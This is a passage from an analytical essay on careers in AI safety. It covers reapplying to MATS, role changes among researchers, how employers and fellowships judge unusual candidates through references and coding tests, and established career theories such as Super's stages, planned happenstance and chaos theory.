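None of this shows that waiting a year makes people stronger applicants. Suppose MATS rejects 100 applicants. Twenty of them are strong and would each have a 30% chance next time, while the other 80 would each have a 2% chance. If all 100 reapplied, about 8% would get in. But suppose only 15 of the strong applicants and 12 of the others reapply, because the strong ones came close last time or are more determined. Between four and five of those 27 would get in, or about 18%, which is more than double the earlier rate even though nobody has improved.

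Some of the difference may also come from applicants improving between attempts, though not necessarily as researchers. MATS suggests that they may have thought more about AI safety by their second attempt, or may simply write a better application once they have seen the form.

The application form asked only whether people had applied before, so some returning applicants may never have been rejected. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one former fellow was considering taking part again. MATS (2026) recommends recording which round people previously applied to and the outcome, which would at least separate former fellows from people who narrowly missed a place.

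MATS could measure improvement by scoring each person's old and new applications against the same standard, without telling the scorers which was which. This would still miss people who did not reapply, who may have improved just as much in another job.

The data are mildly encouraging for someone deciding whether to reapply. An earlier rejection clearly does not rule people out, but mentors ranked only about one returning applicant in seven. What a person does between attempts probably matters more. rmoehn thought their biggest mistake had been trying to produce results and get hired from the start, when they should have spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning. They later added that they had changed research areas too often, so they had to start each project from scratch.

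### Changing roles within the field

Vael Gates has changed roles several times without leaving the field. According to Nonlinear, Gates took a master's in psychology at Cambridge and began a neuroscience PhD at Berkeley in 2016. An interest in computer models of thought led them to CHAI, where they first encountered AI safety. They did one technical safety project, but most of their doctoral research was about how people collaborate.

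Few jobs combined AI safety with social science, so Gates decided to "make up a job" as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. Stanford HAI's *Vael Gates* (2021) describes a plan to study how AI researchers understand the risks of AI. Gates was also working on community building by then, and told Nonlinear that they should not be considered an AI safety researcher.

Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that offered individual calls to experienced machine-learning professionals interested in safety. The earlier project was good preparation because it was about how similar people viewed AI safety. Arkose later announced that Victoria Brook would take over as director and Gates would become head of community at FAR.AI. FAR.AI's staff profile, *Vael Gates*, lists a later job there as head of content.

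In January 2026 Gates founded another organisation, Humans in Control, which recruits volunteers to campaign for AI safeguards before the 2028 American election. Jon Warnow replaced Gates as director on 10 August. Humans in Control (2026) explains that the main task had become building and managing a grassroots organisation over several years, and that Warnow, who had co-founded the climate campaign 350.org, had much more experience of this. Gates planned to keep helping while looking for a more suitable role.

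Both times Gates handed over an organisation, it kept running under someone else. The second time, a senior job also went to an experienced outsider, the kind of person who often struggles to get into the field. In the staged funnel, though, giving up a job looks like a step backwards because a job is the final stage.

Justin Shovelain moved from technical safety research to strategy, the study of what governments, companies and others should do about AI. He began reading about AI risk around 2003 on SL4, an early mailing list about future technology, and chose his university courses with the problem in mind. He started a PhD but stopped after joining a fellowship at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI.

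From 2017 to 2021 Shovelain worked on strategy with David Kristoffersson, and their collaboration grew into the research institute Convergence Analysis. He kept his technical interests after this move. His forum profile lists fundraising and teaching among his earlier work, and his posts from spring 2025 include one on AI arms races and one that classifies the ways a measure can stop being useful once somebody tries to maximise it, a common problem in training AI.

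People also move towards technical work. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba (2026) describes leaving communications for alignment research. She had managed MIRI's communications team for about a year and a half and then helped Eliezer Yudkowsky write and launch a book. After the launch she had too little to do, and she thought mathematical problems had always suited her better.

On 1 January 2026 Duleba began preparing for research full-time with John Wentworth, who was still working on abstraction. She knew a lot about computer science and software engineering but had large gaps elsewhere, so she spent more time studying than developing new ideas. A few hours of Wentworth's explanations gave her about a week's work. She also planned to write up ideas that he had never properly explained in public, so her experience in communications was still useful. The move made her position less secure,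 because she had left MIRI and was waiting to hear about a grant.

Someone else who had left MIRI went to London to become a better machine-learning engineer at ARENA, the month of skills training that comes near the beginning of Mikhail's roadmap. In *Retrospective* they describe how explaining half-formed ideas to other participants led to a new research project. Both people had already worked at a well-known safety organisation but still needed training that the funnel reserves for newcomers.

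Others stay in the field and keep much the same occupation, but move to a different kind of organisation. Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before taking his first government job, at the British AI Security Institute, as he explains in *Why I joined AISI*. In *Reflections on AISI*, from 2026, he calls it his favourite job so far but says he is leaving for family reasons. He plans to start a nonprofit for alignment research in the San Francisco Bay Area.

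Some MATS alumni were considering similar changes in 2024. One thought AI governance badly needed people with technical knowledge. Another planned to finish a research project and then decide whether to continue or try something less direct, such as grantmaking or helping to run a programme like MATS. A funder who counts only researchers would record a move into that less direct work as a failure, even if it helped several other people do research.

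### What a single survey misses

There is little published information about fellowship alumni who go back to unrelated work. In the 2024 MATS survey, about 16 of the 72 respondents did not describe their main work as alignment or control. One was a postdoctoral researcher who worked on other topics but still thought about alignment research in their spare time. Another respondent, whose job MATS does not report, said the fellowship had made them feel they did not belong in the AI safety community and had slowed their interest.

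A count of current jobs would record everyone working outside AI safety as lost to the field, although some seem much more likely to return than others.

A single survey can also make a programme look better than it is. In 2019 rmoehn was doing funded alignment research and would have counted as a success, but a few months after the funding ended, they had given up.

No known data set follows the same people for long enough to measure how many return after leaving. The alumni MATS surveyed in 2024 had finished the program at most about two years earlier, and some had finished less than a year earlier. MATS ran another survey in 2025 but does not appear to have published a comparison of the same people's answers across the two.

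Other programmes stopped following up with participants even sooner. Arkose (2025) held calls with 311 professionals and asked them six months later what had changed. Six months is too short to show the outcome for someone like the urban planner, who needed about two years to find a permanent job. Arkose then closed for lack of funding, so it is unlikely to contact those people again.

Most of these programmes are also too new for their records to show long absences. Even perfect records from MATS would cover less than five years, and the commenter who had worried about AI since 2000 was probably away for longer than that.

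A better study would contact the same people every year, including rejected applicants, and ask separately about paid work, unpaid work and whether they hoped to return. An easier start would be to use LinkedIn, as Clay did. Its job histories usually include dates, so researchers could see who left for a few years and came back. But they rarely include hobbies, so the commenter would appear never to have worked on AI safety.

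## How employers and fellowships choose among unusual candidates

An AI safety organisation with money and hundreds of applicants may still have nobody free to supervise a newcomer. In the 23 interviews MATS Research conducted in late 2025, a shortage of supervisors explained much of what employers described. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the mentoring gets worse. Technical organisations therefore look for people who can set their own direction and contribute almost immediately.

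Employers find it hard to tell from an application whether a stranger can do the work. They learn more from having worked with the person or, failing that, from a colleague whose judgement they trust, and they value this evidence above degrees, interviews and even publications. The referee has to be "calibrated", meaning the employer knows what the referee counts as good. Ordinary academic references carry little weight because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

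Suppose two people have each led research teams for 15 years, one at a university and one at a drug company. A former colleague of the university researcher now runs an AI safety team, so an employer can learn in one phone call how that person works without supervision. The drug company researcher has equally warm references, but from people the employer has never heard of. An employer who thinks the two are probably equally good will still choose the university researcher, because the other might need help that the few senior staff have no time to give. So although a shortage of senior staff helps some senior applicants, it keeps out those without contacts in the field, who need a first job there to get the kind of reference that employers trust.

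Besides a lack of supervisors, interviewees said that some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but could not get approval for more posts. The field may also have more willing supervisors than it uses. MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for its winter 2025–26 round, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. MATS may have turned down the other 73% because they were not good enough or because it did not have room for them.

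AI tools could make employers favour experience even more. Interviewees said senior engineers notice when an AI agent has written badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept it. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. This should help experienced engineers from industry, although AI companies fill many of their implementation jobs from within.

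### Operations and management jobs

Employers disagree more about what they want when hiring for non-research jobs. Linnik and Ismaili, both career changers, interviewed employers for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026). Some employers put commitment to the mission first because they thought a new employee could learn the rest. Others put professional skill first because they thought anyone who applies at the field's salaries is probably already committed. An outsider who impresses one employer could therefore fail another's first screen.

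Linnik and Ismaili also suspect that hiring managers mistake unfamiliarity with the field for a lack of commitment. In their later interviews, five people on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested which events and programmes a candidate had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. A public health worker with over 20 years' experience had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, even though public health work often means making decisions with too little information.

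Hiring insiders has drawbacks too. At one organisation, people without an operations background ran operations as if it were research, and colleagues had to correct the results. The interviewee with the most hiring experience thought the best sign in an operations candidate was previous work at a nonprofit, where people learn to deal with funding cycles and legal obligations.

Some outsiders do get hired. Speakers at BlueDot Impact's 2026 panel *AI Safety Needs Generalists* included Joping Chai, who joined Apollo Research after working in consulting, online retail and Singapore's civil service, and Yordanos Asmare, who joined FAR.AI after more than a decade in venture capital, startups and charities. Both manage staff and hiring, which differ less between fields than setting research priorities does.

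### How MATS chose its fellows in summer 2026

The most detailed figures on selection come from an analysis of MATS applicants dated 10 May 2026. It names no author and is on a general web-hosting service, not MATS's own site, but its author had application records and mentors' ratings. It also refers to work on the "Sanyu-side", and Sanyu Rajakumar runs the MATS application process, according to his MATS staff profile, *Sanyu Rajakumar*. The analysis is probably an internal working document, and a note about saving something to "project memory" suggests that an AI assistant helped produce it.

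Nothing indicates that anyone outside MATS reviewed the analysis, and it contains mistakes. For example, according to the summary, application data explain at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, but the detailed results include a figure of 34%. The tables are more reliable than the text around them, but they also need checking against each other.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round, and about 600 applicants for empirical research got through the language model's screening and scoring to reach the mentors. MATS made about 120 offers across all subjects. According to MATS, the score for empirical applicants combined three ratings:

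score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Before this calculation, MATS reduced the research ratings of applicants without directly relevant experience, to 85% of the original for people from an adjacent area and 60% for people from a distant one. An applicant rated 3 on everything would score 3.0 with directly relevant experience but 2.4 with distant experience. The discount is reasonable if people from other fields take longer to become productive, but MATS had no mentors' ratings from that round to check whether 60% was about right.

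A single score also hides differences between mentors. Those studying the inner workings of models seemed to favour mathematics and research skills, while those working on control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills. An industry engineer might therefore do much better with the second group.

### References

The MATS figures support what employers said about references. In MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. They ranked 4.4% of the 296 applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI, compared with 9.2% of applicants without such a referee.

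These gaps don't show how much the references mattered. Someone with a referee at a safety organisation has probably worked or studied there, and might have done well without the reference. Industry referees may be more common among people applying in subjects where mentors ranked fewer applicants. About three-quarters of the people mentors ranked had no referee at a safety organisation, so having one is not essential.

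A better test is whether fellows with these references later do better work. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares 86 fellows from the winter 2025–26 round. Mentors gave the 32 fellows with a referee at a safety organisation an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 an average of 7.31. But among the 59 fellows with complete data, knowing about the referee did not help predict mentors' ratings once reviewers' scores for the applications were taken into account. The reviewers may have picked up the same information elsewhere in the application, or may have given higher scores partly because of the referee.

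Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning received lower ratings than those without one (7.18 against 7.67), although applicants with such referees had been more likely to be ranked in the summer 2026 round. With so few fellows, the difference in ratings could easily be chance, and treating any type of referee as a measure of ability would be unwise.

### A coding test and mentors' ratings

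For several rounds, MATS used a standard coding test from CodeSignal. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports how well the scores predicted admission, measured by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

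During the fellowship, mentors rated fellows on their technical skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The table shows how the test scores related to admission and to these ratings. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The last column comes from MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which combined several kinds of application data.

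| MATS round | Test and admission (AUC) | Test and mentors' ratings (correlation) | Variation in ratings explained by application data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% |

The test predicted admission, partly because reviewers used it in their decisions, but it did not predict which fellows mentors would rate highly.

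The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable, because MATS had less information about applicants in the first round. They probably also exaggerate how much the applications could predict. Each calculation covered only 55 to 67 fellows, and in a group that small, even irrelevant data will seem to explain some of the variation. Nine sets of random numbers, about as many as the types of data MATS used in summer 2025, would on average explain roughly 14% of the variation among 67 people.

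The mentors' ratings are imperfect too. Mentors who rated a fellow highly on one of the four qualities tended to rate them highly on all four, so they may have formed a general impression and scored each quality to match. Some of the unexplained variation also comes from things no application could reveal, such as whether the project worked or whether the fellow got on with the mentor.

MATS concludes that applications can help to identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the strongest applicants is largely guesswork.

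### Range restriction

The coding test might also seem useless because of range restriction. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, and it admitted them partly because of their test scores. If nearly all the fellows scored well, the small differences between them could not predict much, even if the test was good at separating strong applicants from weak ones.

Suppose the correlation between test scores and later performance is 0.4 among all applicants, and a programme admits only the top 5% by score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the correlation among those admitted will be only about 0.16. With 70 fellows, the programme could not distinguish that from zero, so it might drop a useful test.

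MATS did not choose by test score alone, so the range of its fellows' scores was less restricted than this. An AUC of about 0.7 means that many successful applicants scored lower than some unsuccessful ones. Those lower-scoring fellows must have had other strengths, such as an excellent publication record. Weaker coders among the fellows may therefore have been stronger in other ways on average, which could push the correlation down to zero or below.

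The summer 2026 round had the same problem. MATS's combined score had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting which empirical applicants mentors would rank, but only 0.68 among those who reached the last stage. The 0.82 is partly circular, because mentors could not rank applicants the score had already eliminated.

*A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares MATS's combined score with results from a five-hour engineering test run by OpenAI and Anthropic. The correlation was only 0.05 among the 87 people who finished the test. All of them had already passed several rounds of selection, and MATS acknowledges that the correlation would probably be higher among applicants in general.

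The analysis recommends that MATS drop the coding test or give it less weight. That is reasonable when choosing between applicants who are already strong, but the data can't show that MATS could safely ignore the test when choosing from everyone who applies. Dropping it could also hurt unusual candidates, such as a self-taught programmer who does well on the test but has no publications or contacts in the field. The analysis recommends keeping publication records and drawing more attention to references from safety organisations, which would not help such a candidate.

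Comparing strict and lenient admission rounds could help show whether interview scores predict how fellows do. The organiser of a smaller fellowship reported interviewing 37 and 40 people in two rounds with about 15 places each, but only 22 in each of two spring rounds, when most applicants got in. Scores should vary more among the people admitted in spring, so any link with later performance should be easier to see. MATS has become more selective, with its acceptance rate falling from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, but it could admit a few people with middling scores each round and see how they do.

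### A researcher and a manager apply for the same job

In 2025 a young person who had spent six months unsuccessfully applying for fellowships argued that the field's entry programmes focus too heavily on researchers. They counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for work other than research, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. Someone who is a good researcher but a brilliant advocate may therefore try to become a researcher, because that is the route they can see. Many people who now do policy work or run organisations also entered the field as researchers, so they may be using their second-best skills.

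The argument's main example is two people applying for a senior job managing staff. One did MATS, became a safety researcher and was promoted to research manager. The other has an MBA from a competitive business school, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety mid-career. The young applicant thought many employers would consider the MATS alumnus more committed, even if the manager had pledged to give away 10% of their income or started an AI safety group, and even though MATS was a normal step in the alumnus's career.

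A commenter with a lot of hiring experience said they would also choose the MATS alumnus, but for a different reason. They had trained researchers to be adequate managers, but could not teach the MBA graduate enough technical knowledge to decide which research mattered most. They set a low bar for commitment and had hired at least four people who looked less committed than either applicant.

A former civil servant who teaches university mathematics agreed. They had once taught the subject to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation, and every student dropped out. One class is limited evidence, though, and a manager may only need to understand research well enough to question it, not to do the mathematics.

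Reports about generalists provide some contrary evidence. The senior professional described earlier, who had no AI safety experience, learned enough within weeks to do excellent work with outside institutions. But that job probably did not involve choosing research projects. Cameron, who moved from product management in finance to research management at MATS, is a closer counterexample. Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees disagreed about research managers. One insisted on experience close to research, while another thought seniority mattered more.

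The commenter's argument also depends on somebody training the researcher to manage. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes a resident, Joe Hajj, who interviewed more than ten managers in the field and found that new managers typically get no training. He is piloting workshops for new managers. One of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees described researchers who had become managers out of duty, not because the job suited them.

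The MATS alumnus is probably the better choice for a job that involves setting research priorities. The manager's experience should usually count for more in a job running an office or managing a programme's staff. The commenter admitted that a familiar credential helps, because employers know what success at MATS looks like. They said a different person reading the CVs might have rejected two or three of their four unusual hires.

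Employers may require familiarity with the field even for non-research jobs. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* reports that advertisements for these jobs often attract hundreds of applications but between zero and five qualified applicants. To qualify, people needed general competence, strong commitment and a meaningful knowledge of AI safety. By that definition, an excellent manager who started reading about the subject last month would not be qualified.

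### Proposed remedies

Some organisations told MATS Research that they would like four-week work trials purely for hiring. They thought these could assess four or five times as many candidates as a fellowship, though they would produce less research. Only three such trials fit into three months, so assessing more than three times as many candidates would require larger groups or less supervision per person. Employers also complained that three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently, and four weeks would make this harder. A trial would give outsiders a chance to prove themselves without a reference, but someone with a full-time job might have to resign to take part. MATS Research gives no results from such trials.

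Short contracts are easier to combine with another job. They worked for Marais, at least as a way to get a first offer, and three of the urban planner's four references came from work he did during his search. A contract can therefore provide the reference that an outsider lacks. Contracts are better suited to work on a website or a budget than to management. There are no figures on how often they lead to permanent jobs.

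Employers could also describe jobs in ordinary professional terms. In the later interviews, five people from outside the field described advertisements that combined several different jobs, and four said the terms did not match those used elsewhere. An experienced product manager may miss a suitable vacancy advertised as a "generalist" role. Clearer descriptions would take little extra work, and an employer could test them by advertising the same job in two versions. They would not help applicants whose references the employer could not interpret.

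Employers in the MATS Research interviews also wanted mentors to write a structured evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as research judgement, speed and independence. The halo effect in MATS's own ratings suggests that these evaluations might mostly reflect the mentor's general impression of the fellow. They also wouldn't help people who had never won a fellowship.

A shared assessment would help outsiders more. One interviewee suggested learning from the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship, which gave a single national test to people with graduate training in any subject. It tested whether they could write, analyse a problem, recommend a solution and communicate well. Those who passed got what the interviewee called a "free ticket", recognised by every federal agency, and then two paid years in which they and their employer could see whether the job was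 a good fit.

All those agencies belonged to one government, whereas AI safety employers would each have to decide whether to trust the result. They would have good reason to ask for evidence first, because MATS's scores predicted so little among its fellows. A trial should include employers who agree to hire some people with middling results, or range restriction will make it impossible to judge the assessment. It would also need paid jobs to be available at the end.

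Kairos is building a less ambitious tool, a directory called Talent Commons. Organisations contribute data about applicants who consent, and other employers can search it. MATS and Constellation are helping with an early pilot. The directory could help employers find someone who narrowly missed a fellowship, but it could also spread one organisation's mistaken judgement to all the others. It won't include people who have never applied to a participating programme.

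The Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation ran in Berkeley from June to August 2026, let generalists show what they can do. It paid 27 residents to carry out projects with help from experienced people in the field. Two residents worked as chiefs of staff to senior figures, who can now describe their work to other employers. BlueDot Impact describes the residency as a programme for people early in their careers, so it does little directly for a manager with 20 years' experience. Two residents organised a three-day Lateral Workshop for experienced professionals, which gives them time to make contacts but not to show much work.

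The organisers hope that most residents who want a job will have a full-time one at an "impactful" organisation by late August 2027, 12 months after the programme's end. They have not yet published any placement results. Some residents may find work with the organisers, since Kairos has raised $50 million and is hiring for ten roles. Counting those jobs separately would show whether the residency had also persuaded other employers to hire people they did not already know.

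## Career theories that do not assume fixed stages

Career researchers were debating stages long before anyone described the path into AI safety work as a funnel. The best-known staged theory comes from Donald Super, an American psychologist who revised it for decades. Later theorists gave more weight to luck, instability, movement between employers or personal values.

### Donald Super's life stages

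Super thought people look for work that fits how they see themselves, and that this view changes with experience. The Tertiary Education Commission, a New Zealand government agency, says he extended a colleague's three stages of development to five. *Super's theory*, on careers.govt.nz, gives an age range for each stage.

| Stage | Age | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Birth to 14 | Form a picture of themselves and of work in general |
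| Exploration | 15 to 24 | Try things out and make a tentative choice |
| Establishment | 25 to 44 | Build skills and settle into an occupation |
| Maintenance | 45 to 64 | Keep adjusting to improve their position |
| Decline | 65 and over | Do less and prepare to retire |

If Super was right, people should do most of their exploring when they are young and then build on what they learned. He thought people were ready to make a career decision once they had explored systematically and understood themselves and the occupations open to them. Counsellors who follow him encourage students to try many things before they choose, and help older clients with the tasks of their stage.

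The theory of fixed career stages has influenced public policy. Bright and Pryor (2019), in *The Chaos Theory of Careers*, point out that Canada's Blueprint for Career Development, which Australia and others imitated, has three phases for the years up to early adulthood and only one for the rest of life.

Bright and Pryor, who have a rival theory, describe Super's stages as following one another inevitably. This is a little unfair to his later work, in which he accepted that people's stages may not match their ages and that they go through the stages again when they change careers. The urban planner who joined MATS began his search at 57, an age associated with the maintenance stage, but spent the next year and a half exploring, as the later version of the theory allows.

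American workers seem to follow the broad pattern of trying things out early and settling later. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure in 2026* (2026), 74% of workers aged 16 to 19 had been with their employer for a year or less in January 2026, compared with 9% of those aged 55 to 64. But the data don't show anyone going through five stages in order, and some older workers had only recently joined their employer.

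Letting people repeat stages made the theory more realistic but also harder to refute. If people can return to exploration at 30 or 60, finding them exploring at those ages is no longer evidence against the theory. The theory would still be weakened if career changers regularly settled into new occupations without exploring first.

Super left little room for luck. Bright and Pryor quote his 1957 claim that "given sufficient knowledge, there is no such thing as chance". He argued that even a brick falling on someone's head is predictable, in the sense that researchers can work out how often such accidents happen. An insurer can use that rate, but an individual can't use it to predict whether a brick will hit them.

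### Planned happenstance

In a 1999 article, Kathleen Mitchell, Al Levin and the psychologist John Krumboltz described an approach they called planned happenstance, which treats unplanned events as a normal and often useful part of a career. They argued that people can make lucky events more likely and get better at using them.

McMaster University's *Planned happenstance and your career* (2023) has readers rate themselves on the five skills of planned happenstance theory. Curiosity means looking for new things to learn, and persistence means carrying on after setbacks. Flexibility means being willing to change one's attitude or circumstances. Optimism means seeing new opportunities as attainable, and risk-taking means acting without knowing how things will turn out.

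A person can plan for luck by talking to more strangers. If each conversation has a 2% chance of producing a job lead, ten conversations give about an 18% chance of at least one lead and 100 give about 87%, although nobody can predict which conversation will matter. The real chance will be lower if all the strangers know the same few employers. The school principal's meeting with a coach at a conference is close to a textbook case of this kind of luck.

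Krumboltz restated the idea in 2009 as happenstance learning theory. He described a career as the product of countless learning experiences, some planned and some not. He therefore wanted counsellors to stop steering clients towards a single decision. He thought they should use personality and interest tests to suggest what a client might try next, not to name the right occupation. He also wanted them to judge their work by what clients did outside the session, rather than by how decided clients felt at the end of it.

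Krumboltz advised people to stay active. The University of St Andrews' *Planned Happenstance; or, not having a plan* (2024) recommends volunteering, work shadowing, part-time work, short courses and talking to people. It adds that Krumboltz did not oppose all planning and that short-term plans can help.

According to a summary by careers.govt.nz (2016), Krumboltz's theory predicts that people with the five skills will get more out of chance events. Researchers could test this by measuring the skills first, then following people for several years and recording the opportunities they met and what they did with them. If people who scored high did no better than others with similar opportunities, that would count against the theory. Interviewing successful people afterwards would be a much weaker test, because a lucky break can make someone more optimistic.

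Persistence and flexibility often require opposite choices. rmoehn spent four years trying to become a safety researcher and later regretted changing research areas so often. A list of five good qualities doesn't help someone in that position decide when to carry on and when to change. If they succeed, an observer can credit whichever quality they showed.

The advice also favours people who can afford to work unpaid, as career changers in AI safety have found. The careers.govt.nz website lists saving for periods of unemployment as helpful, but people need spare income to save.

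### How often chance changes a career

Bright and Pryor say research from the past 30 years clearly shows that most people think chance events have had a significant effect on their careers. They cite six works as examples, including three of their own studies with colleagues and *Luck Is No Accident*, a career advice book by Krumboltz and Levin. The claim is believable, but the six works are not six independent pieces of evidence for it.

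Survey reports that chance affected people's careers do not show how much difference it made. A chance meeting might lead one person into an occupation they had never considered, while another might get a job only a month sooner than they would have anyway. Both could truthfully say that chance had affected their careers. To find out whether an event was decisive, researchers need some idea of what would have happened without it.

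Bright and Pryor's own example has this problem. In 2018, Harley Windsor became the first Indigenous Australian to skate at the Winter Olympics. He discovered the sport at nine, when his mother took a wrong turn and stopped at a McDonald's opposite an ice rink, and he went into the rink to look. Many other children must have wandered into ice rinks by accident and never skated again. Windsor's visit mattered because of what he did afterwards, and perhaps also because he had abilities that a later visit to a different rink would have revealed.

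People may also understate the role of chance when they describe their careers. Bright and Pryor suggest that they may explain away a lucky event by giving it a cause. The school principal had a similar worry about their own account. Surveys could therefore overstate or understate the importance of chance.

Researchers also need to agree on what chance means. *Incorporation of Chance Into Career Development Theory and Research*, a review, defines a chance event as one that the person neither planned nor could predict. It finds that most theory and research have failed to take these two features into account. By this definition, an unexpected job offer after a hundred emails is a borderline case, since the person was trying to get one. (A career shock, by contrast, needs to be only partly outside a person's control.)

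Random selection would give better evidence of how luck affects careers than people's memories do. If a fellowship had more equally good applicants than places and chose among them by lottery, researchers could compare the careers of those selected and those turned away ten years later. The difference would show how much that one piece of luck had mattered, at least for similar applicants.

A trial of the advice would need to randomly assign clients to happenstance-based counselling, ordinary matching of interests to occupations, or a waiting list. By Krumboltz's standard, it should then compare what the clients did over the next year or two. Their enjoyment of the sessions would mostly reflect how likeable the counsellors were.

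### The chaos theory of careers

Pryor and Bright first published their chaos theory of careers in 2003 and developed it in a 2011 book. They object to Super's stages and to the matching approach of John Holland, who sorted interests into six types. Holland's clients get a three-letter code for their strongest interests and a list of matching occupations. Pryor and Bright admire the method's simplicity and speed, but think it leaves out nearly everything that changes.

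In *The chaos theory of careers*, Bright and Pryor (2011) describe people and their workplaces as complex systems that keep changing and affect each other. A traffic light is a simple closed system, because nothing outside it alters the order of its colours. A career, by contrast, is open to illness, love, recessions and new inventions, and nobody can list all the influences in advance.

In such a system, effects need not be proportional to their causes, so a small event can redirect a career. The match between John Wentworth's private research and MIRI's newly published work was a coincidence of this kind. The theory predicts that such events will be common and that nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter.

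Complex systems often settle into patterns, which mathematicians call attractors. Bright and Pryor, who do not think careers are random, use four of these attractors to describe how people approach their careers.

| Attractor | Everyday example | In a career | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Water running down a plughole | Pursuing one fixed goal | The person may miss signs that the goal no longer makes sense |
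| Pendulum | A pendulum swinging from side to side | Seeing only two options | There are usually more than two |
| Torus | An engine's cylinders firing in a set order | Following a routine or a fixed series of steps | The routine fails when something new happens |
| Strange | A body that keeps changing but stays recognisable | A pattern that never quite repeats and can change suddenly | Nobody can fully predict it |

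A counsellor who relies on Holland's codes is using the point attractor, and one who relies on Super's stages is using the torus. Bright and Pryor accept that either approach can help for a while. But they think the fourth pattern is the realistic one, and that counsellors go wrong when they treat either approach as a complete description of the world.

Bright and Pryor advise people to learn to plan without becoming attached to a single plan, or even to a plan A and a plan B. They want people to know how to revise, pause, abandon and revive their plans. They also recommend that people try small experiments, choose risks they can recover from, and keep checking the results. Clients should take their hunches seriously, in Bright and Pryor's view, because experienced people sometimes notice a pattern before they can explain it. A client in a financial crisis may need to take any available job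 first and think about their career later.

### Whether chaos theory is more than a metaphor

Chaos has a precise meaning in mathematics. It describes systems that follow exact rules but in which tiny differences at the start grow until prediction becomes impossible. A short calculation shows how this works. Start with any number between 0 and 1, and keep applying this rule:

next number = 4 × current number × (1 − current number)

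The tenth result is about 0.04 when the starting number is 0.300 and about 0.62 when it is 0.301. The two series stay close for the first few steps and then diverge. The process is not random, since the same starting number always gives the same series.

To show that careers are chaotic in this sense, researchers would need to measure some quantity repeatedly and find that small differences in it grow in the same way. Stories such as Windsor's can't show this, because they are equally likely if careers follow no hidden rule and are just full of accidents.

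Bright and Pryor also point to how badly tests predict careers. Even the best combinations of tests rarely correlate above 0.4 to 0.5 with later outcomes, which usually leaves at least 75% of the variation unexplained (0.5 squared is 0.25). Bright and Pryor attribute this to complexity, but inaccurate tests and ordinary luck would also leave a lot unexplained, as would range restriction, which may have affected MATS's coding test.

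The theory is also hard to refute because almost any career fits it, including a conventional one. Under the theory, any event, small or large, can have a large effect or none, and people's habits are stable but can change suddenly.

One could test Bright and Pryor's theory by comparing people who narrowly won a place on a programme with people who narrowly missed one. Similar careers five years later would count against the theory, because a small initial difference would have faded instead of growing. If their careers had moved far apart, that would give the theory some support, though a sceptic would reply that a paid fellowship is a large event, even if the difference in test scores was tiny.

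At present the theory is more useful for talking about careers than for explaining them. Its advice to try small experiments and keep failures recoverable is still sensible whenever the future is uncertain, whether or not the uncertainty is mathematical chaos. The attractors may also help a counsellor notice that a client is stuck between two options or clinging to an old goal.

### The boundaryless career

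In 1960 the sociologist Harold Wilensky defined a career as an orderly, predictable series of related jobs, each with more prestige than the last. By the 1990s many researchers thought that such careers were disappearing. Michael Arthur and Denise Rousseau's edited book *The Boundaryless Career* (1996) proposed a different model, in which people build careers across several employers. Its contributors studied settings where this was already common, including Silicon Valley and the film industry.

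*Are All the Stable Jobs Gone?* (St-Denis and Hollister, 2023) explains why researchers expected jobs to become less stable. Large firms once trained their own staff and used seniority pay and job security to keep them. As technology changed faster, firms had less reason to pay for skills that might soon be out of date. They trained less, promised less security and hired more people from outside. Employees then had less to gain by staying, and often had to change employers to get ahead.

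Robert DeFillippi and Arthur divided the knowledge a person can carry between employers into three kinds: knowing why (their motives and sense of who they are), knowing how (their skills and expertise), and knowing whom (their contacts). The urban planner brought plenty of skills and expertise to MATS but had to rebuild most of his network.

The theory predicts that people will change employers more often than earlier generations did, and that those with portable skills and outside contacts will do better when they move. It implies that people should develop skills that other employers want and keep up contacts outside their own organisation. Steady or lengthening job tenures would count against the first prediction. The second would fail if people with outside contacts gained no more from moving than people without them.

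The word "boundaryless" has never had one clear meaning. Arthur and Rousseau also applied it to people who stay with one employer but have a reputation outside it, and to people who turn down a promotion for family reasons. It could even cover someone who sees their future as open, so a person can have a boundaryless career without ever changing jobs. Rodrigues and Guest (2010), in *Have careers become boundaryless?*, discuss complaints that the concept is fuzzy and hard to measure.

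Critics also think the theory gives individuals too much credit for how their careers turn out. *Beyond the duality between bounded and boundaryless careers* reviews this objection and the complaint that researchers have focused too much on the boundaries of organisations. Occupations, industries and countries have boundaries too. For example, someone with the skills and contacts for a government job in AI policy may be ineligible because of their citizenship.

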